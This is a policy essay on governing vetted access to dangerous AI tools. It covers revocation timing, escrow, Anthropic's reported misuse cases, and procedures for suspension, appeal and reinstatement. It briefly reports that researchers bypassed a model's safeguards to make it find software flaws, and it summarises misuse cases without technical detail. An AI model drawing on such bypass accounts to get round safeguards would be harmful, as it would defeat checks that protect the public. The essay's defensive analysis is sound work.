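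Splitting the key among three separate bodies, any two of which can use it together, may be better than giving it to a single judge. If each body has a 5% chance of being corrupt, independently of the others, the chance that at least two are corrupt is about 0.7%, compared with 5% for an equally trustworthy single judge. Similarly, if each body has an independent 5% chance of being unreachable at a given moment, at least two will be available more than 99% of the time.

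For vetted biology, escrow seems acceptable. Ana has already given her name to the issuer, so she loses much less privacy than an anonymous blogger would. The company can also block her pseudonym immediately and write to her through the account, so it needs her name only if she doesn't answer or the danger is urgent. The bodies holding the key should still record every request, publish how many they grant, and tell Ana afterwards unless doing so would endanger an investigation.

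Escrow doesn't help when someone divides a dangerous project among several companies, because no single company would have enough evidence to ask for a name, and unlinkability would prevent the companies from connecting the parts. The companies could share tickets from mildly suspicious visits and ask each user to prove that no more than two of the tickets are theirs. This would catch a careless person, but to catch a careful one, somebody would have to see the whole project. For the most dangerous tools, that may justify letting the issuer know which companies Ana uses.

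## Whether revocation comes too late once knowledge has been obtained

When an issuer revokes Ana's status, the companies stop answering her questions, but she keeps the answers she already has, whether in a notebook, on her laptop or in her memory. If she downloaded a full copy of a protein-design tool, she can keep using it as long as she has a computer that runs it.

One argument against spending much on fast revocation is that it comes too late. A restricted model is dangerous because of the knowledge it supplies, and someone who means harm will ask for the important things first. Nobody is likely to notice until afterwards, and by the time every provider has closed the account, the person already has that knowledge.

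The argument that revocation comes too late applies only when misuse began before the revocation, which isn't the case for most revocations. If Ana leaves her job having asked only about gene therapy, she has obtained no dangerous answers, and closing her account stops her, or anyone who gets hold of her login, from obtaining any. When misuse did begin earlier, the strength of the argument depends on how quickly the user accumulates useful help.

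### A simple model of how help builds up

Suppose someone begins a dangerous project on day 0, and by day *t* has obtained a share

1 − e^(−*t*/τ)

of all the useful help the tool could give. The constant τ sets the pace, because after τ days the person has about 63% of the help. The model is only illustrative, and nobody has fitted it to data.

The table applies it to three kinds of project. Day 8 is roughly the delay estimated earlier for a stolen account, and day 25 is roughly the delay for a researcher who leaves her job. Sending notices immediately and cancelling keys would cut the 25 days to 17.

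| Access ends on | A few answers are enough (τ = 5 days) | A month of help (τ = 30 days) | A long project with repeated troubleshooting (τ = 180 days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 18% | 3% | 0.6% |
| Day 8 | 80% | 23% | 4% |
| Day 17 | 97% | 43% | 9% |
| Day 25 | 99% | 57% | 13% |

If a few answers are enough, bringing revocation forward from day 25 to day 17 withholds only about 3% of the help. If the project needs help for many months, it withholds about 4%, because the person has obtained little by either date. The gain is larger in between. In general, moving revocation from day *t*₂ to an earlier day *t*₁ withholds a share e^(−*t*₁/τ) − e^(−*t*₂/τ), which is largest when

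τ = (*t*₂ − *t*₁)/ln(*t*₂/*t*₁).

For days 17 and 25 this gives a τ of about 21 days, and the gain is then 14%.

Fast revocation works much better against a thief, even when answers come quickly. If τ is 5 days and the thief starts work as soon as he takes over the account, he has received about 2% of the help after three hours and 80% after eight days.

These figures are measured from the start of the misuse, which may be long before anyone notices it. If a researcher misuses a tool for 60 days before she is caught, she has already received 28% of the help if τ is 180 days, and practically all of it if τ is 5 days.

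The curve also makes early answers the most valuable, which may be wrong. Some projects produce nothing until almost every part works. If someone needs 90% of the help before their project produces anything, they reach that level after about 12 days when τ is 5 and about 414 days when τ is 180. Revocation on day 25 would then be too late in the first case, but in the second it would prevent the project from producing anything.

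### A few answers or sustained help

Most published tests provide little information about τ, because they measure how well a model answers, not how often someone would need to return to it. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* examined eight AI companies. The most common tests were public question sets, and models soon scored so highly on them that it was unclear how the scores related to real danger.

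Anthropic has also run controlled trials in which some people plan a task with AI help and others have only the internet. These trials can show that AI help improves a plan, but not how much more help people would need to carry it out. According to *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, a critique of Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos 5, some evaluations may have involved fewer than ten experts, and only three experts gave feedback on chemical weapons.

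One reason to expect a long τ is *tacit knowledge*, the practical skill that people gain by doing laboratory work and can't easily get from instructions. Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that it isn't much of a barrier. One of their examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. If written instructions are enough, someone could save the model's answers in an afternoon and never need it again, however long the work took. But one success doesn't show how many others failed, and making explosives takes different skills from growing microbes.

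A case in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) suggests that revocation can still be useful after a user has obtained knowledge. A group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets. The group test-fired one, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude what had gone wrong. Users who lose access can keep the answers they saved, but they can no longer ask the model about problems they didn't foresee.

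In another of Anthropic's cases, criminals used a stolen AI key for roughly three weeks to attack one organisation after another. If someone had cancelled the key in the first few days, much of that work would have had to stop or move elsewhere.

Finished tools can keep working after access is revoked. The group in Yemen had built simulation software that runs without Claude, and kept it after Anthropic banned its accounts. In Mali, someone who was probably a consultant to the state intelligence service used Claude to build a telephone surveillance system. Anthropic's ban interrupted further development, but the system ran on local computers and kept working.

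None of these cases is about biology, and all come from one company, but they suggest that a single value of τ is too simple. Someone may need an hour of help to write a plan and months of help to make it work.

### Five scientists' accounts

Anthropic's report of 10 September 2026 also describes five cases in which the company closed accounts that scientists had used for research that could support biological weapons. As far as Anthropic knows, no company had published such evidence before. The scientists were in places where Anthropic doesn't offer its models, and none of the cases involved Fable or Mythos. The scientists were therefore not vetted users whose status had gone out of date, but their cases show what closing an account can do.

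| What the scientist used Claude for | Length of use | What Anthropic knew of the purpose | After Anthropic acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A funding proposal on a virus, for work at a military institute | Not stated | It could serve vaccine research or make the virus more harmful | The operator who supplied the access was back within days, and the research continued |
| Planning and analysis for experiments on another virus | Several weeks and thousands of messages | The institution was credible and the plan was at an early stage | The scientist kept help that Anthropic judged to be mainly clerical |
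| A funding proposal on a third group of viruses | About an hour | The same findings could help weaken a virus or strengthen one | The draft was already complete |
| A collection of toxins and software to modify them | Not stated | The stated aim was new medicines, with state support | Anthropic reports no return |
| The redesign of several toxins | Not stated, but it included quarterly progress reports | The aims were largely medical, but the scientist wanted the reports kept vague | Anthropic reports no return |

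The one-hour case best supports the irreversibility argument, since no realistic system of notices would have closed the account in time. But the scientist obtained only a funding proposal. To get further, they would still need the money and probably months of laboratory work, during which they might want more help.

In the first case, the ban delayed the user by only a few days. Accounts are easy to replace, and Anthropic banned 11.4 million of them in the first half of the year, or about 63,000 a day (Anthropic, 2026). A ban from a vetted programme should keep people out for longer, because a researcher would need a new identity, institution and project to get back in. No such programme has published figures on how many banned researchers regain access.

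In the second case, the limits on what the scientist could obtain seem to have mattered more than the ban. Anthropic's filters had kept this work off its stronger models, so the scientist got little from several weeks of use. In the last two cases, the filters let most of the work through because Anthropic built them to stop novices from making known weapons, not to judge new research on toxins.

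Anthropic doesn't claim that any of the five intended harm. Jacob Klein, its head of threat intelligence, said the company didn't know whether the military institute's research "was meant to be weaponised" (Volz, *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*). In a separate 30-day search of activity linked to institutions of hostile states, Anthropic found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

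Outside experts disagreed about what the cases meant. Andrew Weber, a former US defence official who had reviewed the findings before publication, went further than Anthropic, telling Volz that they were examples of "state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using AI. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar interviewed by Gounder (2026) in *Anthropic report*, said it wasn't possible to tell how the research related to any weapons programme. He pointed out that the viruses were existing threats to public health and that armed forces also study diseases to protect their troops. He would want to see the scientists' publications, funding and other evidence about the country. Another expert told Gounder that the cases were consistent with legitimate researchers wanting the same help as their American and European colleagues.

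Outsiders can't settle this, because Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions and countries, partly to protect the scientists. Anthropic also has an interest in how people read the cases, because it runs a trusted-user programme and concludes that such programmes are the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities.

### Duties that outlast access

Governments have long dealt with people who lose access to secrets but still remember them. Americans who receive a security clearance sign an agreement that still binds them after they leave, unless the government releases them in writing. They must return classified material, and if they disclose secrets they can be prosecuted and lose any money they earn from it.

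Courts have enforced such duties strictly. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published a book about the fall of Saigon without first letting the agency review it. In 1980 the Supreme Court let the government take his profits, even though the government conceded for the purposes of the case that the book revealed nothing classified. But these penalties mainly deter people who have something to lose and expect to stay within reach of the courts, and they did not stop Edward Snowden, who had also signed secrecy agreements, from leaking classified documents.

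An AI company could write similar duties into its terms. When Ana's access ends, she would have to delete any model she had downloaded, keep restricted answers confidential, and answer questions about her past use for perhaps two years. The company can't verify that she deleted every copy. The duties shouldn't stop her from using what she has learned. Scientists have to keep records so that others can check their results, and a new employer may hesitate to hire someone who can't discuss part of her work.

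Export controls address this problem before the knowledge is shared. Under US rules, showing certain controlled technology to a foreign national in an American laboratory counts as exporting it to that person's country. The laboratory may need a licence first, since nobody can retrieve the knowledge later. The controls also continue to apply after the technology is shared, so even years later the recipient may need permission to pass it on.

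These rules have large gaps because they exempt published information and most basic research intended for publication, which would include much of Ana's work. They can also be crude because they sort people largely by nationality. *Anthropic, please don't ruin bio for everyone*, a guest post by an anonymous biologist, recounts that Fable 5 went offline in June 2026 after the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals. An order like that stops thousands of honest scientists along with anyone dangerous.

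### Limiting what someone can obtain before revocation

Stricter vetting before first use is most valuable when a malicious user needs only a few answers. With a τ of 5 days, halving the delay before revocation from 25 days to 12.5 cuts the help a malicious user obtains from 99% to 92%. A better first check that turned away one malicious applicant in ten would cut the average help across all malicious applicants by slightly more. With a τ of 180 days, halving the delay cuts the help from 13% to 7%, a much larger reduction than the better first check would achieve.

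The stricter check burdens honest applicants. If it takes two weeks longer for each of 10,000 researchers, it adds about 380 years of waiting in total, and if it wrongly rejects 1% of them, it shuts out 100 scientists. It also does nothing about people who become a threat after they join.

A company can instead widen access in stages. A newcomer might spend the first 30 days with tools that supply only 20% of the help a malicious user would want. If the company caught a malicious newcomer on day 25, he would have at most that 20%, compared with 99% under full access. A patient attacker could behave well for a month, so the company should ask for new evidence, such as a conversation with the head of the laboratory, before it opens the next stage. Honest scientists would have to wait too, and 30 days is a sixth of a six-month project.

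Limiting a grant to one project restricts the kind of help as well as its duration. Ana could get detailed answers about viral shells for gene therapy but not about how viruses spread. Anyone who stole her access would face the same limits. However, research often leads in unexpected directions. Ana might have to stop and apply again every time she followed up a surprising result, and some scientists would write vague project descriptions to avoid this.

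Retained logs let investigators find out what somebody obtained, though they can't undo the disclosure. They have to be kept for longer than misuse usually takes to detect. If misuse of a Mythos model went unnoticed for 60 days and nobody had saved the early conversations, Anthropic's 30-day default would leave logs for only days 30 to 60. With a τ of 5 days, those logs would contain only about 0.2% of the help. Keeping logs for a year would solve this, but it would put a year of Ana's unpublished ideas at risk from a leak or a curious employee. The company could encrypt older logs and open them only for a specific investigation.

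Once someone has dangerous knowledge, the best remaining chance to stop them may be in the laboratory. In the case involving the military institute, Anthropic shared its findings with government authorities and other AI companies. The provider could also alert a vetted researcher's institution. Ana's university can lock her out of the laboratory, check its stocks and ask her colleagues what she has been doing, none of which an AI company can do.

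A mistaken notice could damage a researcher's career far more than a closed account would. Her university might suspend her to protect itself, and a report to the police or an intelligence agency could affect her for years. Anthropic's cases show that a company may know little about a scientist's purpose even after reading her conversations. A provider should normally notify the institution first and contact the authorities directly only if the danger is urgent or the institution seems to be involved. The provider should state what she asked and when, without guessing at her motives.

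## Suspension, appeal and reinstatement

A researcher can lose access even when nobody suspects her of anything. In the summer of 2026, this happened to some of OpenAI's vetted security researchers and to everyone who used Anthropic's two newest models.

### The error at OpenAI

The researchers belonged to Trusted Access for Cyber, which OpenAI now runs under the name Daybreak. The programme relaxes some safeguards on cybersecurity work for people who have passed an identity check. In August, some members of its lower tier, Daybreak Blue, found they had lost access. OpenAI later said on a help page that it had corrected a technical issue in its verification process and removed access from the affected accounts. It called this "our error", apologised, and told the users to apply again, but did not guarantee approval.

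In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), one user reports losing access without warning after more than a month, then reapplying on the advice of OpenAI's support staff. The new check found the user ineligible, and support could neither restore the old approval nor change the new result. Another user exchanged more than twenty messages with automated support without learning why their status had changed. Nobody has confirmed these accounts, but they fit OpenAI's policy that support can't override a verification decision or give details of the checks behind it.

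OpenAI's explanation doesn't make clear what went wrong. If the fault deleted valid approvals, OpenAI should have restored them from its records. If the fault let people in without a proper check, which fits OpenAI's wording better, OpenAI lacked good evidence of who they were, and it was reasonable to verify them again. In either case, a user whom the new check wrongly rejects needs to know which fact is in dispute and to reach someone with the authority to correct it.

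OpenAI gives more information when a user breaks one of Daybreak's security rules. Individual members must keep a physical security key registered to their account, and OpenAI can withdraw their access if they don't. OpenAI notifies them which requirement they no longer meet, and they keep their ordinary account and chats. But they have to verify their identity again and go through another review to regain access. That seems excessive, because a missing key is no evidence that someone's identity or purpose has changed.

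### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, it received a US government order to cut off all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, including its own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern. The order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

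Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards to make it identify software flaws. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws, but it also trained a new classifier to block the technique. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some US organisations. These were over 100 companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored general access on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

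Anthropic didn't know its users' nationalities, so an order against some of them cut off access for all of them. An issuer that had recorded its researchers' nationalities could have cut off fewer people. But that record would also make it easier to exclude scientists by nationality in future, so an issuer should think hard before collecting this information.

Anthropic objected to the procedure as well as the result. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a transparent and fair process set out in law and based on technical facts. Researchers could reasonably ask for a similar process when an AI company withdraws their access.

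### What other systems provide

Most established systems allow a person's access to be stopped quickly and leave any dispute until afterwards. The table compares five of these systems with the ordinary appeal routes of OpenAI and Anthropic. The deadlines in the first five rows are long-standing, and the responsible bodies may have changed them.

| Decision | Grounds for stopping access | Notice and time to respond | Who reviews it |
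|---|---|---|---|
| US security clearance, defence contractors | Any doubt about whether access is consistent with national security | Written reasons; 20 days to answer and 15 days to appeal | An administrative judge, then an appeal board |
| US select agent approval | Membership of a barred category, or reasonable suspicion of matters such as terrorism | 180 days for a written appeal that gives its factual basis | The department responsible for the approval |
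| US hospital privileges | An investigation, for up to 14 days; longer if delay could put someone in imminent danger | At least 30 days to request a hearing | An arbitrator, officer or panel not in competition with the doctor |
| UK doctors, interim suspension | Risk to the public, without any finding on the facts | A hearing first, then a review at least every six months | A tribunal, then the High Court |
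| Accounts under the EU's Digital Services Act | Illegal content or content that breaks the terms | Reasons when the restriction starts; at least six months to complain | Staff as well as software, then an outside body |
| OpenAI accounts | Breach of its policies or terms, or a suspected security problem | An appeal form; no fixed deadline for a reply | OpenAI |
| Anthropic accounts | Breach of its policies or terms, or use from an unsupported place | An appeal form; no fixed deadline for a reply | Anthropic |

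The US hospital rules are conditions for legal immunity, so hospitals have a strong incentive to follow them. They also keep short suspensions fairly private, because a hospital that clears a doctor within two weeks doesn't have to report the suspension to the National Practitioner Data Bank. A programme that warns every AI company on the first day of a suspension doesn't give researchers that privacy, so it has to compensate by correcting mistakes quickly.

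Under the British rules, an interim suspension can last 18 months before a court has to approve an extension, even though the tribunal that imposes it doesn't decide whether the allegations are true. A postdoctoral researcher suspended for that long could easily lose most of a contract.

Clearance holders get a fairly full procedure inside the government but little review by the courts. The Navy refused a clearance to Thomas Egan, a labourer at a submarine base, because of his criminal record and past drinking, and then dismissed him. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the board that hears federal employees' appeals could not review the merits of the clearance decision. The board could still check that the Navy had followed its own procedures, such as giving Egan notice and a chance to respond.

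*Egan* offers only limited support for unreviewable decisions by AI companies. The Court relied on the president's authority over military secrets, which a private issuer doesn't have. It also preserved outside review of whether the agency had followed its rules, and an issuer could at least accept the same kind of review.

### The companies' own appeal routes

OpenAI's biology terms let the company suspend access at its sole discretion and include no appeal process. A researcher may be able to use OpenAI's general process, which lets people whose accounts have been deactivated appeal through a link in the notice or an online form. OpenAI promises to respond "as promptly as possible". Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* offers a form for banned users and a review button for members of an organisation whose account is on hold, and warns that replies are taking longer than usual.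 Neither company promises that someone uninvolved in the original decision will review the appeal.

Anthropic's form also requires the user to log in to the banned account. If a thief has taken over Ana's account and changed the password, she cannot use the form. A vetted programme could avoid this by confirming her identity through her university, whose contact details it already has.

About 3% of appeals against Anthropic's account bans succeeded in each half of 2025. In the first half, Anthropic banned 690,000 accounts, received 35,000 appeals and reversed about 1,000 bans. For the second half, a blog post, *Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs and billing separately*, reports 1.45 million bans, 52,000 appeals and 1,700 reversals. If users had appealed at the second-half rate against the 11.4 million bans of early 2026, Anthropic would have received about 2,300 appeals a day.

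A 3% success rate could mean that nearly all the bans were correct or that the reviews were cursory. By contrast, Courthouse News reports that Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body that hears complaints about social media companies, sided with users in more than three quarters of the over 1,500 rulings it had issued by the summer of 2025. In some of those cases, the company may have supplied no evidence. The centre's *Transparency Report* (2025) gives lower rates for disputes where the centre could examine the content, such as about two thirds for restricted goods and services.

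These figures don't show that three quarters of AI bans are wrong, because people choose which cases to appeal and many banned accounts probably belong to spammers. Early appeals by scientists who were refused select agent approval succeeded more than a third of the time, which may be a better guide to how vetted researchers' appeals would turn out. An issuer that expected a success rate close to that would need a separate queue for researchers' appeals, with reviewers who understand biology.

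### How far European law helps

The Digital Services Act (DSA), which governs how online services handle illegal and harmful content, now covers some AI products. The European Commission designated ChatGPT a "Very Large Online Search Engine" on 31 August 2026, according to its *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. The threshold for designation is 45 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* gives an average of 185.6 million for ChatGPT's search function in the six months to September.

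The designation doesn't give Ana a hearing. It adds duties such as risk assessments and outside audits, which apply from January 2027 (Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA*). Under the Act, hosting services, which store content that users supply, must give reasons, and online platforms, which also spread that content to the public, must hear complaints. Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *What We Can Learn from the First Digital Services Act Out-of-Court Dispute* explains that users can take disputes over suspended accounts to certified outside bodies, whose decisions aren't binding.

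A search engine doesn't automatically belong to either category. OpenAI's *DSA Transparency Report* cites a reporting duty that the Act places on platforms, so OpenAI may accept some of those obligations, but that doesn't settle what it owes a vetted researcher. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) describes the new duties as applying to ChatGPT's search function, and a biology model that a laboratory reaches through an API looks quite different. Even where the duty to give reasons applies, it covers restrictions imposed because of a user's content, so it would not obviously help someone whose identity check had failed.

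EU data protection law may be more useful. The GDPR lets people contest certain decisions that software makes alone and that significantly affect them, and ask for a person to intervene. Ana would have to show that losing the tool affected her significantly, which would be easier if her project depended on it. An issuer could avoid the dispute by having a person check every refusal that ends an existing researcher's access.

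### Suspending first and deciding soon

Suppose an automated monitor flags Ana's requests about a pathogen outside her approved project. The provider can suspend her before asking for an explanation, because a suspension should need much less evidence than a revocation. Let *p* be the probability that she is misusing the tool, *H* the expected harm from another day of access if she is, and *C* the cost of a lost day if she isn't. Suspending her does less expected harm than waiting when

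*p* > *C*/(*H* + *C*).

If a day of real misuse does 50 times as much expected harm as a lost day of research, suspension is justified once the probability of misuse exceeds 1/51, or about 2%. At exactly that threshold, about 98 of every 100 suspended researchers would be innocent. Those 98 would lose a total of 1,372 days if each review took 14 days, and 5,880 if each took 60. An issuer can justify suspending people on weak evidence only if it also pays for quick reviews.

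An issuer should normally revoke access for misconduct only when it finds that misconduct more likely than not. The same formula could seem to justify revocation at 2%, since the ratio of harms is the same on every later day, but it leaves out what the issuer can learn by investigating. After a few days, the issuer should have far more information than the monitor had, and it can deal with any remaining doubt by restoring some tools and watching their use more closely. Revocation also damages a researcher's reputation in a way that doesn't depend on the number of days.

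A workable timetable could look like this.

| Deadline | What happens |
|---|---|
| At once | The provider suspends the dangerous tools and tells the issuer, which sends a suspension to the other providers |
| Within 24 hours | The issuer tells Ana what the concern is, which tools it affects and how to reply |
| By working day 5 | Ana replies and may ask her university or a colleague to confirm the facts |
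| By working day 10 | A reviewer who did not order the suspension ends it, narrows her access or revokes her status |
| Within an hour of the decision | The issuer sends the result to everyone who received the suspension |
| Within 30 days | Ana may appeal a revocation to a small panel from outside the issuer |

The first notice should describe the researcher's conduct, for example "questions on 3 and 4 March about making a virus more stable in air, outside your approved work on gene therapy". If sending the notice would harm an investigation, perhaps because the police want to watch for an accomplice, the issuer can delay it. A second official should approve the delay and reconsider it every few days. If someone has stolen the account, the issuer should telephone the researcher or write to her through her university, because the thief may be reading her email.

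The second reviewer needs to read the original conversations before the first reviewer's conclusion, and needs the power to reverse that conclusion. A small issuer with only one qualified reviewer could exchange cases with another issuer. The second reviewer should also be able to ask Ana a question and get an answer the same day, since many suspicious requests will have an ordinary explanation.

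It's less obvious what should happen if the reviewer misses the deadline. If the suspension lapses automatically, a backlog could let a dangerous person back in, but if it continues, the issuer has little reason to hurry. One compromise is to let a senior official extend the suspension once, for ten working days, with written reasons. After that, Ana would get her access back unless the reviewer had found enough evidence to revoke it.

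Some cases don't need this procedure. If Ana's contract has ended, a document from a new employer should be enough. If the issuer made a mistake, as OpenAI did, it should correct the mistake itself by rechecking the evidence it holds and contacting people only about what is missing. Existing researchers should come before new applicants in the queue. Where the original check was sound, the issuer should restore access without a new application.

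### Sending the correction to everyone

A provider that ignores a revocation endangers the public and may be held responsible, but ignoring a correction harms only Ana, and the provider may not mind losing one customer who once looked suspicious. As with revocations, the more providers there are, the more likely at least one will fail to act, and Ana may need that provider's tool for her experiment.

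The issuer should keep a list of everyone it notified of each suspension, including resellers and any university or authority. Any later correction should carry the suspension's reference number, and each recipient should confirm that it has acted on the correction. As a backstop, the provider's software should end every suspension on a set date unless the issuer extends it. Even a willing provider can take time to restore access everywhere. When Anthropic brought Fable 5 back to its own services, it could promise only to re-enable it through Amazon, Google and Microsoft as quickly as possible.

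Reinstating a researcher can take more than changing a status list. Revocation is permanent under the W3C standard, so an issuer that revoked Ana's credential by mistake must give her a new one and tell each provider to attach it to her old account. Providers may also have copied the warning into their own risk scores or ban lists, which changing the issuer's file won't update.

Other laws already require organisations to tell recipients about corrections. Under the GDPR, an organisation that corrects or erases personal data must normally tell everyone to whom it disclosed the data, and must name those recipients to the person concerned if she asks. Under the US Fair Credit Reporting Act, someone who gets an error deleted from a report can require the reporting agency to notify recent recipients, including those who received the report for hiring purposes in the past two years.

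In the correction, the issuer should also distinguish an error from an unproven suspicion. If it confused Ana with somebody else, it should declare the suspension void, so that she can truthfully state on later forms that she has never been suspended. If the evidence was inconclusive, the issuer may keep a confidential record for a limited time, but providers need to know only that her status is valid. In both cases, the issuer should add the lost days to the end of her term.

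### When the head of the laboratory leaves

A suspension can also affect people whom nobody has accused of anything. Suppose the head of Ana's laboratory brings eight members into a vetted programme and then dies, moves abroad or loses access. If their status depends entirely on the head's, all eight must stop work that day. If they then waited 30 days for new applications, they would lose 240 person-days in total, and a doctoral student might miss a deadline that cannot be extended.

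US research funders avoid part of this problem by awarding most grants to the institution. If the lead scientist leaves, the university proposes a replacement for the funder to approve or reject. The select agent rules similarly let a laboratory appoint an alternate for the official responsible for compliance. OpenAI's biology customer is also an organisation, so its contract can continue after any one scientist leaves. A programme that verifies only the head of a laboratory lacks this continuity.

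The issuer can prepare for the departure of a project's head by checking each member's identity and employment separately and asking for a named deputy when it first approves the project. When the head leaves, the deputy takes over supervision for perhaps 60 days, during which nobody can add new members or ask for more dangerous tools. The university then nominates a permanent head or closes the project.

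If the head is suspected of misconduct, the issuer should suspend the whole group's access for the disputed project, since students may be continuing the dangerous work without realising it. Members should keep their tools for unrelated work. A deputy who worked closely with the head on the disputed project shouldn't supervise it, so the university would have to name someone else.

### Whether reasons help offenders

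An offender who learns which request exposed him can phrase the next one differently. He might also invent a more convincing story once he knows what investigators have seen. These risks are greatest in the few cases that matter most.

However, withholding all reasons keeps less secret than it seems to. Anthropic already notifies Fable users when a classifier blocks their request, so anyone can learn roughly where the limits are by trying different questions. A notice can give the date and subject of the conduct without revealing how the monitor works or which threshold it uses. After a failed identity check, an issuer could tell applicants that their name didn't match or that the issuer doesn't serve their country, without explaining how it detects forged passports.

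Some evidence will still be too sensitive to share, such as a tip from a colleague who fears retaliation. The issuer could then give Ana a summary and let an independent reviewer examine the full evidence and question the informant. A summary would be harder for her to contest than the full evidence, so the issuer shouldn't revoke access because of a secret tip unless other evidence supports it.

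### Whether a private company owes a hearing

Because the US Constitution doesn't normally bind private companies, Ana may have no claim if her contract lets the provider end her access at any time. Even a public employer can suspend someone before hearing from them, as the Supreme Court ruled in *Gilbert v. Homar* (1997), where a state university had suspended a campus policeman without pay after his arrest. The Court sent the case back to the lower courts to consider whether he got a hearing soon enough afterwards. It also stressed that the arrest and formal charges gave some independent assurance that the suspension had a basis. A flag from a provider's own software doesn't give that independent assurance.

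A private company's power over someone's work can also create legal duties. In *Potvin v. Metropolitan Life* (2000), an insurer had dropped a doctor from its list of preferred providers under a contract that let it do so without cause. The California Supreme Court held that the insurer could owe him a fair procedure if removal would significantly impair an ordinary doctor's ability to practise in the area. OpenAI and Anthropic are based in California, but a court might not extend the rule to them, and a biologist who loses one model can usually turn to another. Her position would be much closer to the doctor's if one issuer's decision could shut her out of every restricted tool.

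A fair procedure also requires little staff time in a programme with 10,000 researchers. If the issuer suspended 100 of them a year and spent six hours reviewing each case, the work would take 600 hours a year, about a third of one full-time job.
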